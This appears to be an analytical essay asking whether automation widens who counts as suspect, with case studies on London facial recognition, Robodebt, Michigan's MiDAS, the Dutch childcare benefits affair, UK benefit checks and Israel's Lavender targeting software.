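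In 2022 some of the Metropolitan Police's watchlists already held between about 7,000 and 10,000 people, several times the maximum in the South Wales trial. But the force required stronger evidence of a match as it used the cameras more. It raised its threshold from 0.60 to 0.62 in July 2024, then to 0.64 later that month. In the year to September 2025 it scanned more than three million faces and recorded ten false alerts, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Eight of the ten involved Black people, but the police said the sample was too small to establish a bias.

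The number of arrests has grown, but results vary a great deal between deployments.

| Deployment | Faces scanned or people passing | Arrests | People scanned per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | More than 3 million | 962 | About 3,100 |
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | More than 470,000 | 173 | About 2,700 |
| London rail trial, reported in September 2026 | More than 500,000 | None directly | – |

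The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the first arrest total, and SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) gives the Croydon figures. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) gives the rail figures and also reports that the trial cost £320,000 and produced one false match.

Most of the 962 arrests appear to come from the police finding more of the people they could already arrest. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that 549 of those arrested were wanted by the courts and 347 by the police. An officer who recognised any of these people in the street could have arrested them without the cameras.

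Big Brother Watch (2025) pointed out that most of the people the facial recognition system flagged were not wanted. Some people are on a watchlist because they are under a court order, and officers may stop them to check that they are obeying it. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, a large street festival in London, and arrested seven for breaking their conditions. Without the cameras, the other 79 could have walked through the crowd without an officer recognising them.

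Whether those 79 stops widened a category depends on what the police did before. If officers already stopped every registered sex offender they recognised at a festival, the cameras only helped them find more of these people. If they usually stopped only those who were behaving suspiciously, then being on the register has become enough reason for a street check, which is a new use of the register. The second seems more likely, since routine checks were hardly practical when officers had to rely on memory. Many people would consider the checks justified, but the change in how the police use the register is still worth recording.

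### New laws and permanent cameras

In June 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced plans for cameras in London's West End and Soho. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued that policing would fail unless it used technology to keep pace with criminals (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) said the police were "rushing ahead" without regulation. Crow's Nest reported in October that permanent cameras would start scanning shoppers on Oxford Street in December.

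On 4 November 2026 the government announced proposals for a specific law on facial recognition. Police would be able to use the technology only when they believed wanted people could be present. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules, and the government would issue a legal code of practice. The Home Office had already put £11 million into tripling the number of camera vans available to forces in England and Wales. Parliament has not yet passed the law, so forces are getting much of this capacity before the rules are in place.

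Bridges had asked at his original hearing that police use the cameras only where there was a reasonable suspicion or real probability that the people they sought might be present, but the courts did not consider this necessary. The government's version would put a related condition into law, but it may be weak, because an officer could believe on almost any afternoon that some wanted person might walk down a street as busy as Oxford Street. How much the law limits the police will depend on how much evidence they need for that belief.

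The Home Office also intends the law to support "emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies", according to its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). This could bring new tools under supervision from the start, but also make them easier to introduce, because police forces would already have a legal framework for them.

### Police databases and AI in Europe

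The European Union restricts live facial recognition more tightly. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using it in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in listed serious crimes. These exceptions would not cover a search for an ordinary shoplifter. The ban does not apply to searches of recorded footage, which the Act regulates separately. In October 2026 French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters, Crow's Nest reported.

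European police also search large databases automatically for people who seem suspicious. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* describes how airlines must send passenger records to the authorities, whose software checks them for matches that can lead to stops. Austria had recorded nearly 24 million entries at an early stage, although not all airlines were included for the first eight months. People are added to the database because they have flown, whether or not anyone suspects them, though most will never hear from the police.

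A single old record can affect how a police officer sees someone. *Towards a Sedimentology of Information Infrastructures* describes an officer who looked up a boy and called him a pickpocket, although his latest entry said only that he was suspected of theft. She was in a control room answering a researcher's question, so she could not speak to him or check what he was doing. On the street she might have judged him differently. As police do more of their work through databases, more of their first impressions may come from entries like this one.

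### Phone cameras that also check seat belts

Traffic cameras are a simpler example of a new use. In March 2020 the Australian state of New South Wales began using photographs from roadside cameras to fine drivers for phone use. Software picks out likely offences, and a person checks the pictures before anyone is fined. In July 2024 the state began using the same cameras to fine people for not wearing seat belts.

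The cameras came first, and were then used for seat belts because a picture of a driver's hands usually shows the seat belt too. The state had required people to wear seat belts since the 1970s, and police would have fined unbelted drivers if they had seen them. The change gave the cameras a new purpose, but it mainly extended the reach of an existing rule. The new use does not fit Koops's definition of function creep very well, because the government changed the law openly and announced the date.

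The category could still widen to include borderline cases. Suppose a passenger has put the shoulder strap under her arm because it was rubbing her neck. A police officer at the roadside might tell her to move it and let the car go, but someone checking a photograph can only approve or reject a fine. If reviewers approve most of these cases, drivers will start to receive fines for something that officers used to settle with a warning. The state could check by comparing how many fines were for incorrectly worn belts and how many were for missing ones, before and after the cameras took over.

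### Does better targeting spare other people?

Police often argue that technology lets them concentrate on the right people and leave everyone else alone. An officer looking for a young Black man in a grey coat may stop several people if she has only that description, but may need to stop only one if she has a photograph and a reliable camera. Brayne also said in *Big data may amplify existing police surveillance practices, study shows* (2017) that data could reduce some inequities in policing, such as general suspicion of minorities.

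Her fieldwork also includes an example of software that might hold a category steady. A Los Angeles supervisor told her that a cluster of crimes used to mean ten or twelve, but now that crime was low, people reacted to three or four. This closely resembles the drift that Levari and colleagues found in the laboratory. The supervisor thought computer predictions helped him avoid such overreactions, but they would do so only if the software applied a fixed standard. Software that marks the same number of high-risk areas every day, however little crime there is, will also send officers to places that would once have seemed quiet.

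False alerts have become less common. SW Londoner reports that they fell from 87.5 percent of the Metropolitan Police's alerts in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025. When officers approach someone after an alert today, that person is nearly always on the list. The accuracy of alerts is not comparable with the outcomes of ordinary stop-and-searches in England and Wales, most of which lead to no further action. A correct alert means that the system has recognised someone, and as the Carnival stops showed, that person may have done nothing wrong.

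The Home Office reports that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5 percent during the pilot compared with the previous year. That may be a real benefit, but it is hard to know how much the cameras contributed without a comparison with similar areas. The figure also does not show whether officers stopped fewer innocent people.

To show that targeting spares people, researchers would need to find that stops after alerts replaced ordinary stops instead of adding to them, which is also the test for net-widening. Croydon would be a good place to test this because its cameras stayed in fixed positions for six months. Researchers could compare ordinary stops there with those in a similar town centre that had no cameras, and count how many people stopped in each place had done nothing wrong.

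## Has automation widened what counts as fraud or overpayment in welfare?

A welfare agency holds records on everyone it pays and can compare them with tax or bank records. With the right software, each extra accusation costs little more than a letter, whereas police using facial recognition still need an officer to speak to each person the camera finds. Agencies in Australia and Michigan used such software to widen what counted as overpayment or fraud, treating an unexplained mismatch between two records as a debt, or even as fraud. Dutch officials also widened the category of fraud, although software played a smaller part there. Newer British and American systems seem mainly to look for more cases under existing rules.

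### From 20,000 checks a year to 20,000 letters a week

The Australian government ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. People on unemployment or student benefits may work but must report their earnings each fortnight, and earning more than a set amount reduces that fortnight's payment. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared these reports with the annual earnings figures that employers gave the tax office.

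*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, describes how welfare overpayments were checked before automation. Comparing the income people reported to Centrelink with their tax records produced about 300,000 mismatches a year. The department ranked these by risk and investigated roughly 20,000 of the riskiest, because checking the rest by hand would have cost too much.

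A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. Its overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains what happened to those 20,000 files. The mismatch only prompted a compliance officer to read the file and ask the claimant about the difference. If that did not settle it, the officer required the employer to give more detail about what it had paid.

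From 2010–11 the department could store the mismatches it had no time for. By October 2014 it had 866,857 of them from three financial years, so cases that staff had once let go were now a backlog that officials could count and value. At 20,000 a year, the department would have needed about 43 years to clear this backlog, and because some 300,000 new mismatches arrived every year, it would never have finished. In September 2016 it began sending 20,000 letters a week, enough to get through the same backlog in about 43 weeks.

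The department could in theory have hired 52 times as many compliance officers and had them check each file the old way. That would have extended its reach without changing what counted as an overpayment. It would probably have been poor value. The Royal Commission thought that the riskiest files, which officers had already reviewed, had probably yielded most of the money.

### How averaging invents a debt

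Instead, the department changed what it accepted as evidence. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight in a warehouse from July to December, then loses the job. From January to June, she claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight and earns another $100 a fortnight in a café. Under a simplified version of the rules, her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. She reports all her café earnings, so she is entitled to the full $500 and owes nothing.

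A warehouse reports to the tax office that it paid an employee $26,000. It lists the whole financial year as her period of employment, as employers were allowed to do. The software then spreads that amount evenly over 26 fortnights.

| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | $2,000 | $100 |
| What the software assumes she earned | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| Benefit she received each fortnight | None | $500 |
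| Benefit the software thinks she was due | None | $0 |

On paper, she was earning $1,100 a fortnight while claiming, enough to reduce her benefit to zero. She had actually earned the money before she claimed anything, but the department treats it as income she hid. It therefore demands back 13 payments of $500, or $6,500, and can add a 10 percent penalty.

Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, had much the same experience. She worked full-time for the first half of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit. The department spread her earnings over the whole year. Uneven earnings like hers were common, according to an article in Austaxpolicy by an expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission. Fewer than 3 percent of people who had earnings while on youth payments had a stable income across the year, compared with about 5 percent on the main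 unemployment benefit and 5 to 10 percent on parenting payments. Most of the others had fortnights in which they earned at least $200 more or less than their average.

Glenn found that averaging sometimes produced a smaller debt than the true one, for example by smoothing away a fortnight of high earnings. But the department's own early analysis, which appears in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that averaging increased debts by about 13 percent overall. When staff applied the method to records from 2010–11, it produced an overpayment in 94 percent of cases. By contrast, about a fifth of the older manual investigations ended with no debt, even though officers had picked the most suspicious cases. The two groups may not be strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that averaging produced debts that an officer would have ruled out.

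### When silence counted as proof

Before averaging a person's income, the department wrote to them and asked them to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply, or could not account for every fortnight, the software filled the gaps with averaged income. It did the same if they only confirmed the annual figure, which many did because the figure was correct. The website carried no warning that this would lead to a debt.

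People had many reasons not to reply. Some had stopped claiming years earlier and had since moved house. Others needed payslips from up to five years before, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff had decided to leave the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website.

The department had good warning from its 2015 pilots, in which only about 40 percent of people made contact. The commission concluded that about 60 percent of the planned reviews would therefore lead to debts that were probably wrong, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, Self Employed Australia's reprint of passages from the full report. The actual figure was higher. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online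 system.

Once there was a debt, the department could deduct it from the person's current benefit, take their tax refund or refer it to debt collectors. The 10 percent penalty was meant for people who had failed to report a change in their income, but often the only evidence of that failure was the averaged figure.

Australian law continued to base benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, but under Robodebt the category of "overpaid claimant" came in practice to include people who could not prove what they had earned years before. Their files contained an averaged income figure as a substitute for actual earnings, but no finding about what they had actually earned. Australian benefit agencies had used averaging long before Robodebt. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, officers resorted to it when a full investigation had failed to establish the fortnightly figures,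 and it caused few complaints. Robodebt used the same calculation in place of the investigation.

### Where the savings came from

The department's emails from 2014 are unusually direct evidence that officials were thinking about capacity. In October, a manager wrote that a meeting about possible budget savings had discussed "the large number of matches we create with no capacity to complete". According to another email, the department had 260,000 mismatches for the latest year and the resources to review about 30,000 of them. A draft of the proposal said the online process would let the department deal with work that exceeded its capacity.

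The November email also said that the riskiest cases would still get the traditional review. Under this plan, an officer would have checked the facts with the employer when the evidence against someone was strongest, while people facing weaker evidence would have had to prove their own innocence. Most readers would probably expect the opposite, since weaker evidence normally calls for more checking.

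Much of the extra capacity came from the lower standard of proof, and automation then multiplied that capacity. From July 2015, a year before the online system opened, staff applied the new approach by hand and processed 100,000 mismatches, five times the old annual number. They could work so quickly because they no longer had to ask employers for evidence. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries.

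Politics mattered too. The government elected in 2013 had promised to reduce debt, and in July 2014 a minister proposed recovering more of the money people owed the state. Scott Morrison, who became social services minister that December, asked for ways to protect the welfare budget and later called himself a "welfare cop". Officials had been working on the idea since early 2014, before he took the post, but they developed it for a government that plainly wanted savings. The Royal Commission describes a policy that was expected to save $1.7 billion over five years and went through cabinet remarkably quickly.

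Managers then judged the scheme by how many reviews it completed and how much it saved, according to the passages that Self Employed Australia reprints. A wrong demand would not have lowered either figure unless the person managed to get it withdrawn. In terms of the break-even formula, the department acted as though it bore none of the harm.

### Who knew that it was unlawful?

In November 2014 a policy adviser in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefit rules, warned that averaging did not comply with the law and could produce the wrong debt. In December a lawyer in the department advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging, and said there would be no change to how the department assessed income. To make the scheme lawful, parliament would have had to change the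 basis of people's benefits retrospectively, which would have been controversial.

Glenn investigated after newspapers ran many stories about wrong debts in the summer of 2016–17. He criticised the letters, the website and the lack of help for claimants, but was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" when the department made its decision. By that standard, a department can stop asking employers for information and still call its debts accurate. The Royal Commission later found that officials had deceived his office about the earlier legal advice.

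The scheme then grew from 220,439 reviews in its first online phase to 928,751 in the two phases that began in 2017 and 2018, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). About four fifths of these reviews came after the scheme's flaws were publicly known. Individual tribunal members had been cancelling averaged debts, but nobody published these decisions, and the department corrected those cases without changing its method. In September 2019 the government's most senior legal adviser concluded that averaging could not by itself prove a debt, and ministers dropped it that November.

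The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. Nobody knows how much of that money people owed. The Royal Commission accepted that some had been overpaid, but doubted that many of their debts were large enough to justify demanding repayment years later. It also could not tell how many would cost more to recover than they were worth.

In 2026 the anti-corruption commission reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell had deliberately misled officials at the Department of Social Services who were helping to prepare the cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson had deliberately misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the head of the Department of Human Services. These findings make it harder to generalise from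 Robodebt, because although cheap processing gave officials a reason to rely on averaging, deception helped the scheme get past people who might have stopped it.

In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million, and that robodebt affected an estimated 450,000 people. The article also gives a figure of $548.5 million, which includes $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for running the compensation scheme, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The compensation is in addition to about $112 million that people received in 2022. The first claimants who chose an individual assessment will not be paid until about mid-2028, more than a decade after the first letters.

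The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That roughly equals the written-off debts plus the two settlements, so much of it is money the government had no lawful basis to demand.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the business rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. Publication would have helped, because the averaging rule was simple enough for a journalist to understand. An auditor would still have needed to check how often the software used the rule, because a rule that decides most files is very different from one that fills a gap in one file in fifty.

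### Inferring fraud in Michigan

Robodebt mostly turned mismatches into debts, but software in the US state of Michigan also inferred that people had meant to cheat. The state's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports, and it also searched old claims. Employers often reported wages for a whole quarter, and MiDAS could spread these evenly over the weeks, so someone who lost a job halfway through a quarter could appear to have worked while claiming.

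An overpayment can be an honest mistake, but fraud under Michigan law required intent. When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to the money. If she gave certain answers, or did not reply within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud without an official reviewing the case. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once they found work. The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

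The agency stopped letting the software decide fraud alone in 2015, and later reviewed the findings it had made since the launch.

| How the agency had found fraud | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| With some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

For findings by software alone, 85 percent is the better estimate of how often MiDAS was wrong. It comes from the later review, which covered more cases than the earlier one behind the 93 percent figure often cited in news reports. In the earlier review, the agency reversed 20,965 of 22,427 automated findings. A reversal meant that the agency no longer considered the person a fraudster, though some of these people may still have received too much money by mistake.

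The staff's record was also bad. They were involved in about 10,000 of the mistaken findings. They may have trusted the software's flags or seen only the information it gave them, or their cases may have been harder. Still, the difference between 44 and 85 percent suggests that even limited human involvement kept some innocent people out of the category.

Michigan's MiDAS software is a clear example of automation widening what counts as fraud. The state needed to establish a claimant's intent, but the software used a failure to respond as the test instead. This changed the category itself, whereas greater reach would have meant finding more people who had lied. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the people accused could sue the state for damages over the violation of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave the settlement final approval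 in January 2024.

### Intent or gross negligence in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefits affair also depended on an inference about people's motives. The tax office paid parents much of the cost of childcare in advance and checked their entitlement afterwards. In 2013 the discovery that organised groups had used Bulgarian citizens to claim Dutch benefits led politicians to demand a tougher approach. The tax office then set up teams to look for fraud among childcare providers, and sometimes treated all of a provider's customers as suspects. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised how the office had stopped the benefits of 232 families who used one childminding agency.

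Officials and courts also read the law very strictly. Suppose a family received €10,000 in a year and was supposed to pay €1,000 of the childcare costs itself, but could prove it had paid only €800. Under the strict reading, it had to repay the full €10,000 rather than an amount related to the missing €200. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this reading for years and abandoned it in October 2019. Judges thereby narrowed the category of parents who had to repay everything, without parliament changing the text of the law.

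The label "intent or gross negligence" made matters worse for many of these parents. Parents who owed the tax office money could normally repay it over two years in instalments they could afford. Those with the label could not get this arrangement, and often could not get help with their other debts either. The label was meant for people who had deliberately or very carelessly claimed too much, but the office gave it to many parents without evidence of either, sometimes because of the size of the debt alone. A large debt is weak evidence of intent, because a missing €200 can create a debt of €10,000.

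The tax office also kept a list of possible fraudsters, the Fraud Signalling Facility, from 2013 until early 2020. More than 270,000 people were on it. Some were listed only because of an unverified suspicion, and they could stay on the list after an investigation had cleared them. People on the list could face extra checks or be denied a payment arrangement, usually without knowing why. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €3.7 million over the list in 2022.

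Software played a smaller part in the affair than it did in Michigan. From 2013 a model scored benefit applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff to examine. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the data protection authority found this use unlawful and discriminatory. The ruinous consequences came largely from the strict reading of the law and from the label, both of which a tax office could have applied with paper files. Automation probably influenced how many families were affected. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents were affected, but the state has since recognised many more.

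In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, a system that searched linked government records for signs of fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to do it. But it held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because neither the people affected nor the court could check how the system reached its results. The state could therefore still use linked records to look for fraud if it built better safeguards into the law.

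The judgment is a useful check on secret criteria, because an agency that has to disclose its risk indicators will find it harder to add new ones unnoticed. It would have helped the childcare parents less, because many of their problems came after they were selected, when officials decided whether a missing receipt was evidence of dishonesty.

### British reviews and bank checks

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model on live claims for Universal Credit, the country's main means-tested benefit for people of working age. The model suggests which claims to review, and staff then ask for evidence such as bank statements. The rules on income, savings and living with a partner stay the same. If reviews also keep the same standard of proof, the model will only change how many overpayments the department finds, or let it find the same number with fewer checks.

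An earlier British system produced many more checks without widening what counted as fraud or overpayment. The department used an algorithm to select housing benefit claims for councils to review. Figures released under freedom-of-information law in 2024 showed that about two thirds of the claims flagged as high-risk over three years were correct, a much worse result than a pilot had suggested. Some 200,000 households went through an unnecessary review, which was a burden in itself. They were not treated as having been overpaid, because councils looked at the evidence before changing anyone's benefit.

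A review can still widen the category if it treats a failure to reply as evidence of fraud or overpayment. Universal Credit claimants who do not respond to a review can lose their payments, and in its national estimates the department has counted some people who failed to cooperate as cases of fraud. Some of them were probably hiding something, but others may have been ill, or may have found a job and lost interest in the claim. As the department reviews more people, it should record separately how many lost money because of what a reviewer found and how many because they did not reply. Growth in the second group would be an early sign of the problem that Robodebt had.

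Whom the model selects also matters. An internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant differences in outcomes between groups, including by age and nationality, for another of the department's models, which flags possible fraud in requests for advance payments. The analysis does not show whether the new model has the same fault. The department already reviews a random sample of claims each year to estimate fraud and error, so it could compare the claims the model selects with that sample and publish the results.

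Bank-account checks are a bigger change, because they use a new source of information. Under the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, the department can require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs that the holder may not qualify, such as savings above £16,000, the limit for Universal Credit. Banks pass on details of matching accounts but not what people spend. The government planned to introduce the checks gradually from 2026. It said that a match would not count as proof and that staff would look into it before making any decision.

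On paper, a person with £20,000 in the bank is outside the rules, as they were before the Act, but the checks make the department more likely to find out. A bank balance can differ from the savings that count under the rules. A claimant might be looking after money for her mother, or have received a kind of compensation that the rules ignore. The match is ordinary evidence if staff ask about the money first, but if they suspend the benefit and wait for her to explain, the balance is close to becoming a substitute for the measure in the rules.

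Inflation, rather than software, has widened the category of people with too much money for means-tested benefits. The £16,000 limit dates from 2006, and prices have risen a great deal since then, so it now excludes people whose savings are worth far less. The bank checks will make this matter more, because the department will find many more of the people who are just over the limit.

### An American centre for fraud leads

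In August 2026 the United States created a body to look for fraud across many public programmes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces Launch of National Fraud Detection Center* (2026) describes a prosecutor-led team that will combine investigators, analysts and shared technology to produce leads for criminal cases. Its members include the FBI, the tax authority's criminal investigators and the inspectors general of departments that run health, housing and social security programmes. Several state officials and South Carolina's Department of Social Services are also partners.

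The announcement presents the centre as a way to find people who defraud several programmes without any one agency noticing. This would extend investigators' reach under the existing rules. Someone who uses the same false identity to claim housing aid in one state and a business loan in another is already committing fraud, and an investigator who can see both files is more likely to catch them. The department announced no new definition of fraud and says it will concentrate on the most harmful offenders, including criminals overseas.

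Widening is more likely to come from using old records for a new purpose. A social services department may hold two different addresses for a claimant because she moved out for three months after a row with her partner. A caseworker who noticed this would probably phone her and correct the file. If the same mismatch goes to a team set up to generate criminal leads, it could prompt an investigation. Nothing in the announcement shows that this has happened, and prosecutors with limited time have good reason to ignore small cases.

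The centre could settle the question by publishing how many leads it receives from each programme, how much money is at stake in them, and how many end in a charge, a repayment or no action. It will need these figures for its own management anyway. Inspectors general could then check what their agencies did before August 2026 with similar mismatches. If cases that used to end with a phone call and a corrected address now go to criminal investigators, the category of suspected fraud has widened, even if every prosecution is sound.

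## Has automation widened who counts as a threat in war, watchlists and border control?

Armies and border agencies also sort people by risk, but they are more secretive than welfare agencies, so much of the evidence comes from leaks and anonymous officials. In Gaza, Israeli commanders reportedly decided to target a much larger class of people individually, and scoring software made this practical. The United States used far less automation when it expanded who its drones could kill and who could be put on its terrorism watchlist. Since 2025, US immigration agencies have changed their rules and tools at the same time, so it is easy to mistake the effects of one for those of the other.

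### From dozens of names to tens of thousands

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, is the main account of Israel's targeting software. It is based on six intelligence officers who served in the war and spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. Outsiders cannot check what they said against the army's records.

In earlier wars, the officers said, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the army could kill at home even if civilians were there. An intelligence officer first had to cross-check the evidence that the man was senior, then find out where he lived and when he was in. Staff could do this for a few dozen names. After the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, the army reportedly made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target, whatever his rank.

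The army had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, so it did not know who most of them were. It turned to Lavender, a program that compares people with known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. His examples of suspicious features include changing phones every few months and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

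*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) describes the method as positive-unlabeled learning. The software learns from a few confirmed militants, and everyone else's status is unknown. The score therefore measures how much a person resembles the known cases. Changing phones may add to that resemblance, but people in a war also change phones because they lose them or give them to relatives.

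At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that the number changed constantly, depending on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". Who was on the list matters more than the total, which is unsurprising given Israel's prewar estimate of about 30,000 Hamas fighters. When the army defined an operative more broadly, B. said, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers, who helped the Hamas government but posed little danger to soldiers.

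### How the bar moved

Officers could widen the list by lowering the score at which a name became a target. B. said they did this on days when nobody scored high enough, because their superiors were shouting for more targets. The army had aircraft and staff ready but too few names to target, like Erikson's mental hospital with empty beds.

Engineers could also widen the list by changing the examples Lavender learned from. A source who had worked with the data science team said these examples included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Training on their phone habits would make the software more likely to pick out other civilians. As with the housing office's retrained network, this could change who was flagged even if the threshold stayed the same.

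Junior staff could reportedly add people too. The army used a tracking system called Where's Daddy? to alert officers when a marked man entered his family home. One source said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the system on his own initiative. He later thought this was a serious decision to leave to someone of his rank.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90 percent were linked to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the same error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. The real number could be higher, because a sample taken at one threshold cannot show how accurate the system is at a lower one. The check also reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, so a police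 officer employed by the Hamas government might count as affiliated without belonging to an armed wing.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure the person was a man, because the armed wings had no women. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The check could catch cases where a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not those where he had given it to his son or brother, which B. said accounted for most of the mistakes.

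The strikes also became cheaper. Officers said the army used unguided bombs on junior militants to avoid wasting expensive ones. Two sources said it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target, up from none before. B. recalled the limit dropping to five after the first week, which made attacks difficult, and then rising again. In terms of the break-even formula, each case cost the army very little to handle, and commanders had decided to tolerate far more harm to civilians.

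### What the army denies

The Israeli military rejects much of this. In a statement to the Guardian, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that the database was a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It said that it had no AI system for predicting whether someone was a terrorist, that analysts examined each target independently, and that its policy on who was a lawful target had not changed during the war. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

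The dispute is partly about which category people mean. Under the laws of war, a member of an organised armed group is a lawful target whatever his rank. That legal category could stay the same while the army changed which members it hunted individually and where it was willing to kill them. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials about the rules and found, according to GDN Online's summary, that officers could now strike rank-and-file fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, not only when they were alone outside. The army told the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but was still acting lawfully, according to The Forward.

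In its reply to the New York Times, the IDF (2025) denied giving officers blanket authority to endanger up to 20 civilians in every strike. Three officers had claimed that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed him. The IDF replied that it knew of no such cases, that they would breach its protocols, and that it could not assess the credibility of unnamed sources.

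Officers can spend 20 seconds on each name even when the protocol requires independent examination. The software's logs could probably establish what happened in practice if they record how long each file was open and which threshold applied that day. An independent inquiry could examine the logs without publishing any intelligence.

More soldiers have since come forward. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *'NAZA'*, describe a documentary based on interviews with 24 of them, again anonymous. Abraham had already used some of their testimony in his earlier articles, so the film is not entirely independent evidence. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*, reports that the military called the film riddled with errors and denied that it had let AI select targets.

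### Did the software or the commanders widen the category?

The timing suggests that commanders loosened the rules before Lavender's lists were in general use. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports that the order giving mid-ranking officers more freedom came at 1 p.m. on 7 October, the day of the attack. According to Abraham, the army approved general use of the lists about two weeks later.

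An Israeli officer said in a 2023 lecture that the army had first used similar software in May 2021, to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. If Abraham's sources are right that the army still bombed only senior commanders in their homes in that period, having the software was not enough to widen the category of people it targeted this way.

Experts interviewed for +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* put the responsibility on people. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said the technology was a problem, but that people decided how the army used it. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, argued that AI gives armies a rationale for violence they already wanted to commit. Abraham and Szor likewise say their film is about orders and policies.

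The other reading is that the wider category would have been of little use without the software. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Daniel, 2026) argues that leaders wanted destruction on a scale that the old procedures could not sustain. According to an Israeli newspaper account it cites, the army's chief of staff told a cabinet meeting about two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

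Many of those targets were buildings, for which the army had another system, known as the Gospel or Habsora. GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, reports that the Gospel could generate up to 100 targets a day, while analysts had previously found about 50 a year. But GRIP thinks that the destruction might have been the same without AI, and that nobody can know. Netanyahu reportedly told his chief of staff that he did not care about targets and that the army should bring down buildings, which supports this view.

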